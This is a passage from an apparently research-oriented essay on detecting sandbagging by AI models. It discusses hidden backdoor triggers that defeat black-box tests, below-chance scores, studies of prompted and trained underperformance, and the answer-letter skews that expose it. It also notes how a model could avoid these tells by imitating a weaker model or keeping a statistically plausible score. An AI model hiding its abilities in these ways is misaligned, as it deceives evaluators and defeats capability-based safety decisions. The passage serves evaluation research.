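Mahran's result is about imitation, but hidden triggers cause a similar difficulty. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that behave identically except when the input contains a secret trigger. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs has to find the trigger to tell the models apart, and cryptography can make that impractical.

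The argument doesn't apply to training, because training changes the model. Two models that give identical answers can give very different ones after the same training, if one already has the ability and the other has to acquire it. Testing a model this way requires access to its weights or to a service that trains it, so an output rewriter, which works only on finished text, can't do it.

### Scoring below chance

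A score well below chance can be a sign of hidden knowledge, and detecting it doesn't require a comparison with a weaker model. A model that knows nothing about a set of four-option questions should get about a quarter of them right by guessing. To do much worse, it has to know something about the right answers and avoid them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to test whether a patient is faking an impairment.

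With 100 such questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average. The probability of getting 20 or fewer is about 15%, so a score of 20 is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance. The probability of getting 12 or fewer by guessing is only about 0.1%.

A score below chance suggests deliberate underperformance, but a higher score doesn't rule it out. A model that scores 40%, or even 25%, could be hiding much of its ability. Even people who fake an impairment rarely score below chance.

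In April 2026, Cacioli tested whether three small open models would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model (*Below-Chance Blindness*). Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring options in the middle of the list, choosing E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%, wherever the right answer was. This lowers a score towards chance but not below it, because E is sometimes the right answer.

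When Cacioli told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen and Phi scored below chance in almost every subject, and Qwen scored 2.4% in economics. So both could avoid right answers, but they apparently did not treat "underperform" as a request to find the right answer and choose another.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether Llama's choices depended on the position of the options or their content. Cacioli rotated the options in 2,000 questions so that each moved to a different letter. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. With the rotated options, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with its normal accuracy of 38.0%.

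The result is clear in the totals but not on individual questions. Llama kept the same letter on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% that Cacioli required in advance to confirm that it was following position. Only one small model showed the effect, and nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would produce it in an honest model.

The 4.3% also shows how the below-chance test can mislead. If A had been the right answer to most of the questions, Llama's preference for E would have pushed its total score below 10% without any avoidance. The test therefore has to allow for the answer key. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of questions whose right answer is letter *i*, and *q*ᵢ the share of the time a model picks that letter regardless of the question. Its expected accuracy is

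*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*q*ₖ

which can't be lower than the smallest *p*ᵢ. Only a score clearly below that floor shows that the model is avoiding right answers.

### Can a model lower its score believably?

In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (November 2026), Gan, Liang and colleagues used this floor to test much stronger models. They asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 250 four-option questions at a stated fraction of their ability. The rarest letter in the answer key was correct for 23.7% of the questions.

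| Requested share of ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | – |

A score of 1.2% is three right answers out of 250, which a weak model could not plausibly produce by guessing. Below-chance scores, which were missing in Cacioli's small models, therefore do appear in strong ones. Such a score isn't evidence of a particular motive, and in this case the model was following instructions. A model that wanted to avoid detection also wouldn't need to score so low. When Gan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner, its score fell from 96.8% to 32.0%, still above the 25% expected from guessing, and its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters.

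In the main experiment, the researchers trained small open models to reach chosen scores. On multiple-choice questions, one model came within 1.9 points of its targets on average, but its errors made the deliberate underperformance detectable. At very low scores, up to 97% of its new errors fell on the letter D. The errors of two Llama models were similarly concentrated on A. None of the ordinary models tested, including the weaker one used for comparison, put more than 30% of its answers on one letter.

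When the trained model was roughly as accurate as the weaker model, the pattern was milder but still visible. The trained model gave its most common answer letter 46% of the time. It answered 41% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 15% for the weaker model, but missed some easy ones that a weak model would get right.

None of this was apparent from single transcripts. Two people classified the errors in 740 transcripts without knowing which model had written them. On the reasoning questions, they found almost the same mix of error types in the trained model and the weaker one. This suggests that each error looked ordinary, but it doesn't prove that an expert would fail to tell the models apart, because the two people weren't trying to.

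The letter pattern also appears only when the model answers by choosing a letter. When a Qwen model had to write a command for a software tool, its errors closely resembled a weaker model's. Even on multiple-choice questions, someone who knows about the check can weaken the pattern, so an even spread of letters is no evidence of honesty.

### Repairing the answer or recovering the ability

If Cedar answers 8 when the correct count is 11, a corrector that can count will fix the answer, whether Cedar miscounted or gave the wrong number deliberately. This fully repairs the output for a reader who only wanted the number.

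However, the corrector must supply the missing ability itself or get it from a source or a test. Finke and colleagues selected software flaws that a larger model could usually find and a smaller one could not. In their final test set, the larger model found 71% of these flaws and the smaller one 8%. If the larger model withheld them, a corrector with the smaller model's ability could restore very few. The report would look clean, so the corrector would have the usual difficulty of noticing an omission, and it could not recognise most of the flaws even if it looked for them.

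But companies will most want to use a generator that is stronger than anything available to check it, and in that case only the generator has the ability it is withholding.

Correcting a generator's answers doesn't help measure its ability. If a generator deliberately fails a test of hacking skills and a corrector fixes its answers, the new score measures the corrector's skill. The generator still has the ability it was hiding, and the developer still doesn't know whether the generator needs stronger safeguards.

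A corrected answer might still help recover the ability indirectly. Taylor and colleagues needed only one good demonstration to restore Cedar's performance on a task, and a correct rewrite could serve as such a demonstration. The developer would then be retraining the generator on the corrector's output.

### Keeping the original outputs

Correction can also remove the evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a generator answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 120 right, far below the 250 expected by chance, with most of its answers on D. A corrector that can solve 90% of the questions then rewrites the answers. The corrected set has about 900 right answers, and its answers are spread across the letters much like those in the answer key. A reviewer who receives only this set sees a capable system and has no reason to investigate.

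A company can save each original draft beside its correction, since text is cheap to store. The corrections show where the generator fails. If a model writes excellent code but a corrector repeatedly has to repair its security reviews, that is worth investigating. The model may be underperforming deliberately or may just be bad at security reviews, but either way the company would know where to try training it on a correct example.

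This works only if the generator can't alter the record. Mahran's analysis supports this condition, because a log that the model can't write to gives an evaluator independent evidence, while an explanation the model writes itself does not. Someone also has to read the log. When the corrected answers are good and customers are satisfied, a company has less reason to pay anyone to study the drafts, and the patterns that Gan and colleagues found appear only when someone analyses many drafts together.

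If the generator imitates a weaker model exactly, neither the saved drafts nor the corrected output will show that it is underperforming deliberately, because the drafts contain no evidence of this for the corrector to remove.
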